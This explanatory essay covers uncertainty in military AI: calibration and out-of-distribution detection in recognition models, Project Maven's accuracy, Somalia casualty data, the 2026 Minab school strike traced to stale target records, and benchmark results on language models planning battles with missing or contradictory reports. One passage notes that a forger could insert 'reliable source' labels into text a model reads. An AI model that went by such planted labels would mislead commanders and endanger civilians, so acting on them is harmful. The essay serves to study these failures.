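In the top row, 20 detections are wrong, four times as many as the stated confidence implies. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since 80 correct detections is almost seven standard deviations below the expected 95. A small test could easily miss the problem, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get eight or fewer out of ten detections right about 9% of the time.

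Overconfidence also compounds when a network merges reports. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence (odds of 19 to 1) in detections that are correct 80% of the time (4 to 1). If two independent detections both indicate a truck, and the chance of a truck was 50% beforehand, the software calculates odds of 361 to 1 when the correct odds are 16 to 1.

Engineers often correct a model's overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax. With two classes, dividing by about 2.1 lowers a confidence of 95% to 80%. The top class stays the same, so the error rate doesn't change, but the confidence is more realistic.

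The right constant depends on the conditions in the test. Suppose that 80 of the 100 detections at 95% confidence came from clear weather, where 76 were right, and 20 came from smoke, where only 4 were right. The original confidence was right in clear weather and far too high in smoke. Lowering it to 80% corrects the average, but 80% is too low in clear weather and still far too high in smoke. In a battle fought entirely in smoke, detections given 80% confidence would be right 20% of the time.

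Calibration can also fail when every picture is sharp and familiar. Suppose half the vehicles in the test were military, and a "military" label with 95% confidence was right 95% of the time. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is military, the same label is right about 16% of the time, because it multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 19, from 1 to 99 up to 19 to 99. The software can correct for this if someone knows the new proportion, but the commander may have sent the drone to find that out.

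### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

The simplest safeguard is to ignore any label below a minimum confidence. This uses only the scores the model already produces, and it rejects pictures that fall between two classes, but it would accept the rubble, which has a confidence of 94%. The raw scores are more informative. Softmax divides by a total computed from them, and the logarithm of that total is about 4.1 for the truck and −1.9 for the rubble, so a threshold on the logarithm would separate the two. This threshold would still miss an unfamiliar picture that produces high raw scores, such as the one with the hot engine.

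Another method measures how far a new picture is from the training data. Just before its last step, the network reduces each picture to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features. The software stores the average and spread of these features for each class of training picture, and uses them to calculate the new picture's distance from the nearest average. The innovation test for a navigation sensor is similar, but it measures distance from the filter's prediction instead of from the training pictures.

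With 100 independent features, the squared distances of ordinary truck pictures average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If a new vehicle differs by four standard deviations in one feature and is ordinary in the rest, its total is about 115, well within the normal range. A picture shifted by one standard deviation in every feature scores about 200 and stands out. The test is therefore better at detecting smoke, which changes the whole picture, than one important detail. The network may not measure that detail at all. If colour never helped it to tell trucks from tanks in training, a red cross on the roof may hardly change the features, so that an ambulance passes as an ordinary truck.

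An ensemble is a group of models that engineers train separately, usually from different random starting values. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar pictures but not on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement is a warning that the picture may be unfamiliar. If five models give a truck scores of 95%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 20%, the average is 59%. Five scores of 59% would have the same average, but would suggest a familiar picture that is hard to classify. Running five models takes about five times the computing power of running one, which is difficult on a small drone. Models that learned from the same pictures can also make the same mistake. If none of those pictures showed an inflatable decoy, all five models may label one a tank.

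None of these methods helps when the software fails to mark a target. Suppose a detector finds 40 of 100 camouflaged tanks and is right about every one it marks. Its confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated even though it doesn't show the operator the other 60.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a list of possible labels instead of a single one and guarantees how often the list contains the right label. Engineers first set aside, say, 99 labelled pictures that they did not use for training. For each picture, they record how far the correct class scored below 100%. They sort these shortfalls from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If it is 70 points, the software then lists every class that scores at least 30% on a new picture. A picture that scores 55% for a truck, 35% for a tank and 10% for a bus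 gets the list "truck or tank".

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its shortfall is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is sorted with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the list contains the right label. This guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces longer lists.

The argument fails if the new pictures differ from the calibration pictures. If smoke pushes the right label below 30% in half of the pictures, the lists contain it only half the time, but the display still shows 90%. Engineers can recalibrate with pictures taken in smoke, but someone has to find out what those pictures show, which may take days or be impossible in a battle.

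The 90% is also an average over all pictures. Suppose nine vehicles in ten are trucks and the rest are ambulances. The lists might contain the right label for 94% of the trucks and only 54% of the ambulances, which still averages 90%. A separate threshold for each class fixes this, but setting the one for ambulances requires enough pictures of them. If the model has no ambulance class at all, no threshold can put the right label on the list.

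Conformal prediction can also use a picture's distance from the training data to flag it as unfamiliar. If the software flags a picture only when it is further from that data than all 99 calibration pictures, it will wrongly flag at most 1% of familiar pictures. The method does not guarantee what share of unfamiliar pictures it will catch.

The table compares the methods in four wartime conditions. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not results of field trials.

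| Method | Needs | Smoke | New equipment | Camouflage and deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum confidence | The model's scores | Misses confident errors | May accept a new vehicle as the nearest known class | A good decoy scores as highly as a real tank |
| Distance from training data | Stored features of the training pictures | May flag nearly every picture, so that operators ignore it | Works if the features differ enough | Fails if the decoy's features are ordinary |
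| Ensemble | Several models and more computing power | Helps, but every model loses the same detail | Works if the models learned different things | A pattern that fools one model often fools similar ones |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled pictures from current conditions | Loses its guarantee until someone recalibrates | Cannot list a class the model lacks | The enemy can choose inputs unlike the calibration pictures |

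### What training cannot teach

Each of these methods has to work out what is unfamiliar from familiar pictures alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this reliably in general, however much training data it has. They counted a method as reliable if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training pictures grows, whatever unfamiliar inputs later turn up.

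One obstacle is that unfamiliar objects can look like familiar ones. At long range, a military truck and a new type of civilian van might look like the same blob to a thermal camera. Suppose the training pictures include the truck but not the van. If one blob in 100 is a van, the best answer is "truck", but if 90 in 100 are vans, the best answer is "unfamiliar". The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the software can't learn from them which answer to give, even with a million more pictures of trucks.

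Detection can also be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, if the possible inputs are unlimited and the detector can draw only a limited range of boundaries between the two. Fang and colleagues also found cases where detection is learnable, such as when the number of possible pictures is finite, familiar and unfamiliar ones never overlap, and the detector can draw any boundary. Digital pictures are finite in number, but even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, so this result is of little practical help.

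The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but detectors can still be useful for particular conditions. A detector may work well for fog if fog makes familiar scenes look different. Camouflage and decoys are harder because they are meant to create the overlap that makes detection impossible. A different kind of sensor may remove the overlap. For example, radar might distinguish an inflatable tank from a steel one when a camera can't.

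### Maven's recognition accuracy

The best-known figures on military recognition software are the Pentagon's figures for Maven, which Bloomberg published in 2024. According to them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts did so 84% of the time. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are for earlier versions of the software.

Two models with the same success rate can have very different faults. If the rate is the share of tanks found, a model that finds 60 of 100 tanks and marks nothing else scores 60%, but leaves 40 tanks for someone else to find. If the rate is the share of the model's labels that are correct, a model that finds all 100 tanks but also labels 67 trees as tanks scores about 60% too, and gives a commander 67 false targets.

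*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan did so only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Combat itself creates this last problem, because a model trained on intact tanks may not recognise a damaged one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises reporting based on the book, the first generation of models did even worse in new terrain with uncertain conditions, where detection accuracy was below 30% and at times below 10%.

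Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the Pentagon's usual nine-level scale for judging new technology does not capture this weakness. A prototype can reach level seven by working in an operational environment and still fail on inputs outside its training data. The drop from 70% to 30% is an example, because a successful demonstration in Afghanistan would have been weak evidence of how well the system would work in the Philippines.

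Maven has changed a great deal since those early models. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone video with a yellow box, and human analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In one exercise, for example, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The report gives no newer figure for recognition accuracy, so the public evidence doesn't show whether the models are now as accurate as the analysts.

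Much therefore depends on how carefully people check the labels, and some check them very quickly. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk* (2026) also includes overreliance on Maven among the reported causes of the Minab strike, though Palantir, which builds Maven's main software platform, disputes that account.

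Software with a high error rate can still be useful if its errors differ from people's. Kraus recounts that during an early U.S. raid, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

A correct detection can also contribute to a wrongful attack. In October 2019, during the raid on the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). A third man, Barakat, lost an arm and said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, even perfect calibration for the class "vehicle"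 would not have protected the men, because the software correctly detected a vehicle but that was no evidence that the people inside were enemies.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting, cited in *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). That investigation, which The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published in November 2026, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The deaths per strike and the changes below are calculated from figures in Bot Mutiny.

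| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, so the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by only about six percentage points, which is also weak evidence of a change because chance could easily produce a difference of that size with so few strikes.

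Maven could have caused some of the increase in strikes, since its aims included finding more targets and attacking them sooner. But other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without new software.

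The comparison also depends on the forces in Somalia having used Maven once they had it. Kraus reports that the special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. They were therefore without Maven for at least part of the "after" period, which makes it harder to blame the software for the deaths. Kraus says they later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. According to Shabibi, engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain alone can't easily explain the errors.

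The casualty counts are uncertain too. Airwars includes strikes that the US military has not confirmed. In early 2020 it listed 61 events since 2007 in which American action had allegedly harmed civilians in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). Of these, 31 had been either confirmed by US Africa Command or rated "fair" by Airwars, which requires at least two credible sources. More thorough reporting after 2017 could raise the count even if no more people died, and deaths in remote areas may never be counted.

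Shabibi reasonably concludes from the figures that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do not show that Maven increased harm either. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no data on Somalia. The article includes no response from the Pentagon, whose records of which strikes used Maven would allow a much better comparison.

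## Intelligence records that are out of date or wrong

Armed forces choose many of their targets long before a war. Analysts study a base or a factory on satellite pictures, decide what it is, and enter their conclusion and the coordinates in a database. Planners call such a site a deliberate target, in contrast to a vehicle that a drone finds by chance on a road. Years may pass before anyone uses the entry. A missile can then hit the recorded coordinates exactly even though the building there is now used for something else.

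In the United States, the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the database of potential targets and gives each a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The main system is the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its more automated replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System, or MARS, is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old.

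Planners then work with these records in the Maven Smart System, which does much more than the recognition models of the early Project Maven. It combines more than 150 data inputs, and staff can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it can also suggest targets and help rank ways of attacking them by fuel and munitions. The accuracy of its image recognition matters less for a deliberate target, because an analyst has already decided what the building is.

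### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon began an inquiry in March but has not published it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, mainly at Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's fullest account, from September, as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

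The school stood on land that had been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The New York Times (2026) also found from satellite pictures that the watchtowers near the building were gone, the walls were blue and pink, and there was a sports field on the asphalt.

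In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the remark never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times in the following years without updating the database, according to an earlier Bloomberg report (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Tim Kaine (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

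In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff had to assess and approve these targets within days, according to The New Indian Express. If they had three days, one team working round the clock could have spent just over four minutes on each target, and ten teams 43 minutes. Preparing lists of proposed targets had once taken hours, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

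Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, received Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school building a military target. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. The site went into Maven with the other candidates and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally then review each target. Officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout.

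Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were not compulsory. A review would have included mapping civilians in the area, but it is unclear whether that would have raised doubts about the school.

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. According to Newswav, satellite pictures show at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school, next to the compound's north-west corner. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds. Either way, the precision suggests that the missiles hit where planners had aimed them.

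Reported death tolls for the Minab school attack differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) says that Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in early April: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Amnesty International also counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg's September figure is more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 168 children and 14 teachers. Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime* cites United Nations communications that give at least 168 dead, almost all of them women and girls, which does not fit the prosecutor's figure of 73 boys. Since 168 is the number of children in one count and of all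 victims in another, somebody may have copied the figure with the wrong description.

### Old pictures and older labels

Officials agree that the information about the school was out of date, but published accounts differ on how old it was. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the imagery was seven years old. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets, including the data on the base beside the school, was more than ten years old.

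Seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019, when the walls, separate entrances and playground had been visible from space for at least a year. If both ages are right, planners may have had a picture that already showed a school and a label from before the fence was built. The label would then have been a bigger problem than the picture, and a newer picture would have helped only if someone had examined it without assuming the label was correct.

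CNN's sources said the Pentagon's targeting systems had alerts on old records that needed checking, and that senior commanders set the alerts aside for "expediency". Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The published accounts do not establish whether the school's own entry had an alert.

According to the same report, analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites before those of fixed sites. This order makes sense for finding the enemy, because a missile launcher can move in an hour. But the use of a building can also change, and the longer analysts go without checking it, the more likely its record is to be wrong. Iran's navy had also been a lower priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

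Some early reports now look doubtful. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post article in which one source said the building was on the target list as a factory. Another source mentioned an arms depot in the same area but did not know whether officials had confused the two. Bloomberg's sources later said the building was listed as a naval facility. Details that rest on one or two unnamed people are provisional until the inquiry's findings are published.

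The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week of the strike. But by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, according to Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. One official said the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, while another source said the military could have done both at once.

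In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until at least after the 3 November elections. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* adds that they had not settled the timing, and that bills in both houses of Congress sought to force its release. The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

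### Did people or software fail?

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Semafor that humans were to blame. By their account, the staff who compile target lists overlooked small changes in the satellite pictures and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. Semafor's Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human analysts can. The New York Times' sources also thought new technology was an unlikely cause and attributed the strike to a common human error in wartime.

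The officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg in September were more critical of how staff had used the software. They said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Their mistake resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, but here the staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance.

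Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. But they added that users' understanding of what such tools do often comes to differ from what the contract says.

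These accounts are largely compatible. The label was wrong before it entered Maven, so the software did not create the error. But an officer who believes a program checks old records has less reason to check them himself, whatever the contract says. Palantir's reply is about who was responsible for the data, so it does not rebut the claim that staff expected too much. The inquiry could settle more of this by disclosing what Maven displayed about the site, whether the database's alerts appeared there, and what the staff had learned in training.

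AI could plausibly have caught the error, but only if someone had set it to compare old and new pictures or to search public sources. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike would normally have asked for a computer comparison of satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone did, and a reviewer who saw no reason for doubt would not have asked.

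The sources also have interests in the matter. Palantir sells Maven, and officers whose work is under investigation may prefer to put some of the blame on a program. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, warned Semafor about overreliance on machines, although he might be expected to defend the project. He told Bloomberg that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could hardly find people for it as early as 2017.

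Published accounts also differ on the role of software in selecting the first day's targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 of them. The New York Times reports that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The base at Minab had probably been on an American target list for years before Maven or Claude came into use.

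### Why a stale record looks sound

A stale record usually has no visible defect. The coordinates are valid, every field is filled in, and current satellite imagery shows a building at the listed location. In Minab, there was also a real naval base next door. A navigation filter updates its estimate automatically as new measurements arrive, but someone has to check a database entry against new information. The analyst's 2019 remark would have contradicted the entry, but it was in a different system.

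Reviewers may also be checking something other than whether the entry is still true. A lawyer can correctly conclude that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility is a lawful target, and an officer can correctly confirm that the coordinates match the building, without either check showing what the building is used for now.

Multiple approvals can make a record look more reliable than it is, because the file contains the same signatures whether the reviewers checked new evidence or only read the old entry. Suppose an entry has an 87% chance of being right, and three people review it independently using new images. Each would catch a wrong entry half the time and never reject a correct one. If all three approve the entry, the chance that it is right rises to about 98%. If all three only read the old entry, the chance stays at 87%.

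Reviews can hide a record's age too. If the database shows only the date of the last change, an entry approved last month looks a month old, even if it is based on a picture from 2013. Copying has the same effect, because a strike list compiled today from ten-year-old entries has today's date on it.

If sites change use at a steady rate, it is easy to estimate how many records of a given age are wrong. Suppose 2% of sites change use each year (an invented figure). After seven years, 0.98⁷, or about 87%, of sites still have their original use, so about 13% of seven-year-old records are wrong. The table gives the share of wrong records for other ages and rates, assuming that every record was right at first and that no site returns to its old use.

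| Sites that change use each year | After 1 year | After 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 30% | 40% | 64% |

On a list of 1,000 targets with seven-year-old records, the 2% annual rate gives about 130 wrong entries. Many of those sites might be empty or have a new military use. If one in ten had become a place where civilians gather, the list would still contain 13 such places. Real rates must vary a great deal, since an office on the edge of a base is much easier to convert than a missile silo. An armed force could measure these rates by checking a few hundred randomly chosen old records against new pictures.

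### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had supplied the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the mistake to outdated maps and poor intelligence work. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

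George Tenet, the agency's director, told a congressional committee that year that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort". He said it had suffered because his staff had too much other work. Shanahan similarly complained about the shortage of targeting specialists, and CNN reported that analysts had not managed to update every record before the war with Iran. In both strikes, people who received the information also assumed that someone else had checked it.

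But the school building had once belonged to the base, while the embassy had never been the arms agency's headquarters. An age limit on target entries could have caught the school's entry, but it would have done little about a new entry that analysts had derived from old maps. To catch that error, a planner would have needed to know the age of the maps.

### Four remedies and how they fail

Provenance is the recorded origin, date and handling of a piece of information. A target entry with good provenance would give the date of the image behind each statement, the analyst who interpreted it, and every later review, including whether the reviewer used new evidence. A planner looking at the Minab entry could then have seen whether its label was older than the fence. This works only if people fill in the details, which adds work in a database that already relies on manual entry. A hurried commander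 can also ignore a date, as CNN's sources say some commanders ignored the alerts.

Provenance also doesn't help if a later observation is never added to the target's database entry. Connecting the 2019 tool to the target database would have solved that problem, but someone would still have needed the authority and time to act on the analyst's remark. In the letter, Kaine asks what formal procedures exist for reporting a concern about a target and then reviewing it.

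Another remedy is to lower the system's confidence in a record as it ages. If an analyst is 98% sure of a label and 2% of such sites change use each year, the confidence after t years is 0.98 × 0.98ᵗ. It falls below 90% after five years and to 85% after seven. The software could then withhold any target below 90% until somebody has looked at a recent picture. But if the true rate of change is 5% a year, only about 80% of four-year-old records are right, and the software would still accept them.

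The main practical danger is too many warnings. Suppose 700 of 1,000 targets have ten-year-old records, so they carry a warning. If 2% of records become wrong each year, about 128 of the 700 are wrong and 572 are right. A commander who removed every flagged target would lose 572 sound ones, so he may be tempted to override all the warnings. Briefly checking each flagged target against a new image would be better. At ten minutes each, the 700 checks would take about 117 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 15 analysts. Ten minutes might be enough to notice a playground but not a clinic in a former barracks.

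Image change detection automates part of this comparison. Software aligns an old and a new satellite picture of the same place and marks the differences, such as a new wall or gate. Shadows, seasons and camera angles also produce differences. Suppose the program catches 80% of the sites that have changed use and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On a list of 1,000 targets with 132 wrong records, it would flag about 106 of the wrong records and 174 correct ones, and miss 26 wrong ones. The program cannot detect a new use that leaves the outside of a building unchanged.

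The choice of the older picture also matters. If the software had compared pictures of Minab from 2019 and 2026, it might have found little change, because the school was already there in 2019. To detect the change, it would have needed a picture from when the label was correct. This is another reason to record which picture an analyst used.

A search of public sources could have corrected the Minab record without any satellite pictures. The school had its own website and a label on Google Maps, according to *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, a Slovenian account of the strike. Albergotti, citing Reuters, reports that it also appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any anomaly to a person.

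Public sources also have gaps and errors. A village clinic may have no website, and a map may mark a school that closed years ago. Where a school adjoins a base, a label 100 metres out of place could mark the wrong building. An enemy could also add false school labels to its bases once it learned that such labels delay attacks, so a match should lead to a closer look instead of automatically removing the site from the target list. A missing label is much weaker evidence, because many places where civilians gather are on no map. Treating it as proof that civilians are absent would repeat the mistake of trusting a system because it gave no warning.

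After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, looking for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. One person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. No public test appears to support this, and the remark includes no count of the wrong records the functions miss or the sound ones they flag.

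The benefit also depends on whether staff keep checking records once they have such a tool. Suppose human reviewers alone would catch half of the 132 wrong records and leave 66. A tool that independently catches 40% would reduce that number to about 40. But if the reviewers stopped checking because they trusted the tool, about 79 wrong records would remain, compared with 66 before Palantir added it.

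## Language models given missing or contradictory reports

The Maven targeting platform reportedly includes Anthropic's language model, Claude. A language model is a neural network trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can summarise reports or draft a plan far faster than a person. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists eight American defence initiatives up to July 2025 that use such models or probably do. One of them, Thunderforge, is a prototype meant to turn large amounts of operational data into draft plans and orders.

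In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) think that summarising and writing text are the most directly useful abilities. Much of their material is Microsoft Copilot's answers about its own uses, which are weak evidence of what it can do. But they also had it summarise a handbook and a mission report, which it did well. They were more worried that it answered the same questions differently on different days.

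### How reports reach the model

Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether the enemy still holds a bridge. A drone's recognition software has detected two trucks there, an intercepted radio call suggests that the unit has left, and a villager says he saw soldiers. People or other programs turn these reports into text, which the language model receives as one passage. The model splits the passage into short pieces called tokens, converts each token into a list of numbers, and calculates how strongly the tokens should influence each other. It then calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the passage, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

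A Kalman filter weights each measurement by the variance supplied with it, but a language model has no separate input for reliability. If the recognition software was only 60% confident about the trucks, that figure can affect the answer only if somebody includes it in the text. A label such as "reliable source" is also part of the text, so a forger can add it. Models do give some reports more weight than others, because they are trained on texts in which people treat government statements differently from rumours. But nobody has set these weightings, and they may not suit the case.

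*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses test prompts that tell the model a source's earlier reports were accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. This should make a large difference. If a bridge is equally likely to be held or empty before the report, and a source that is right 95% of the time says "held", the odds that it is held become 19 to 1. With a source that is right 55% of the time, they are only about 1.2 to 1. It would take 15 independent sources of the weaker kind, all saying "empty", to outweigh the stronger one.

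### Nine models and 136 battles

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct public test of how language models plan with poor information. It has 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. It leaves out the names of countries and places, and any scenarios that a model seemed to have memorised. One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. Rebels in a six-storey building have cut off government troops from the airport. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands just behind the building. The troops have four tanks with 18 shells between them, and a dust storm has reduced visibility. The model has to write a plan for reopening the road to the airport.

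Three language models marked each plan out of ten, with up to three points for the choice of targets, three for the allocation of forces, two for timing and two for protecting friendly troops. Li and colleagues converted the marks to a scale from 0 to 1. With full information, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84, and the other two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored just under 0.8. Three large models with openly available weights scored about 0.65 to 0.71. Every model did worse in cities than in open country. Claude, for example, scored 0.94 in open country and 0.80 in cities.

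The other three models were small enough to run on a laptop, and they scored only about 0.2. Small models matter in war because a vehicle that has lost its radio link can't use a model in a distant data centre. The small models also broke the laws of war far more often. Claude's plans complied at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, compared with 31% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory lowered this to 7.5%. The compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to decide, long enough for a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour to cover about 280 metres.

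To imitate the fog of war, the researchers deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences in each scenario. Claude's score fell slightly at first, to 0.82 with 20% missing and 0.74 with 40%, but dropped to 0.52 with 60%. In a separate trial, they replaced the same percentages of the scenario's data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. With 40% replaced, Claude scored 0.48, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

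Li and colleagues also read the plans to see what had gone wrong. When the terrain and the location of civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, models often based the whole decision on comparing those numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to choose one arbitrarily and ignore the other. They did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. The paper doesn't count how often each of these failures happened, so it is unclear how typical they were.

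### How much the scores prove

Replacing a fact with a false report also removes true information. If both treatments had removed the same true information, the false content would account for the difference between 0.74 and 0.48. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because if scores typically varied by 0.25 from one scenario to the next, an average over 136 scenarios would have a standard error of about 0.02.

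However, the researchers deleted whole sentences but replaced individual data points. A deleted sentence might describe something unimportant, such as the age of a building, while a replaced data point might be the position of the enemy's guns. Some of the difference in scores may therefore arise because the replaced facts were more important. A better test would delete exactly the data points that the other trial replaces, and then compare the scores.

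There is no human baseline either. Legal experts wrote the marking checklists and checked a sample of the marking, but no officers planned the same battles with the same missing or false reports. An experienced officer who received the wrong position for the enemy's guns might also attack the wrong place. A score of 0.48 shows that false reports made Claude's plans much worse, but not that a person would have done better. The published marking scheme also gives no points for noticing a contradiction or sending a patrol to resolve it.

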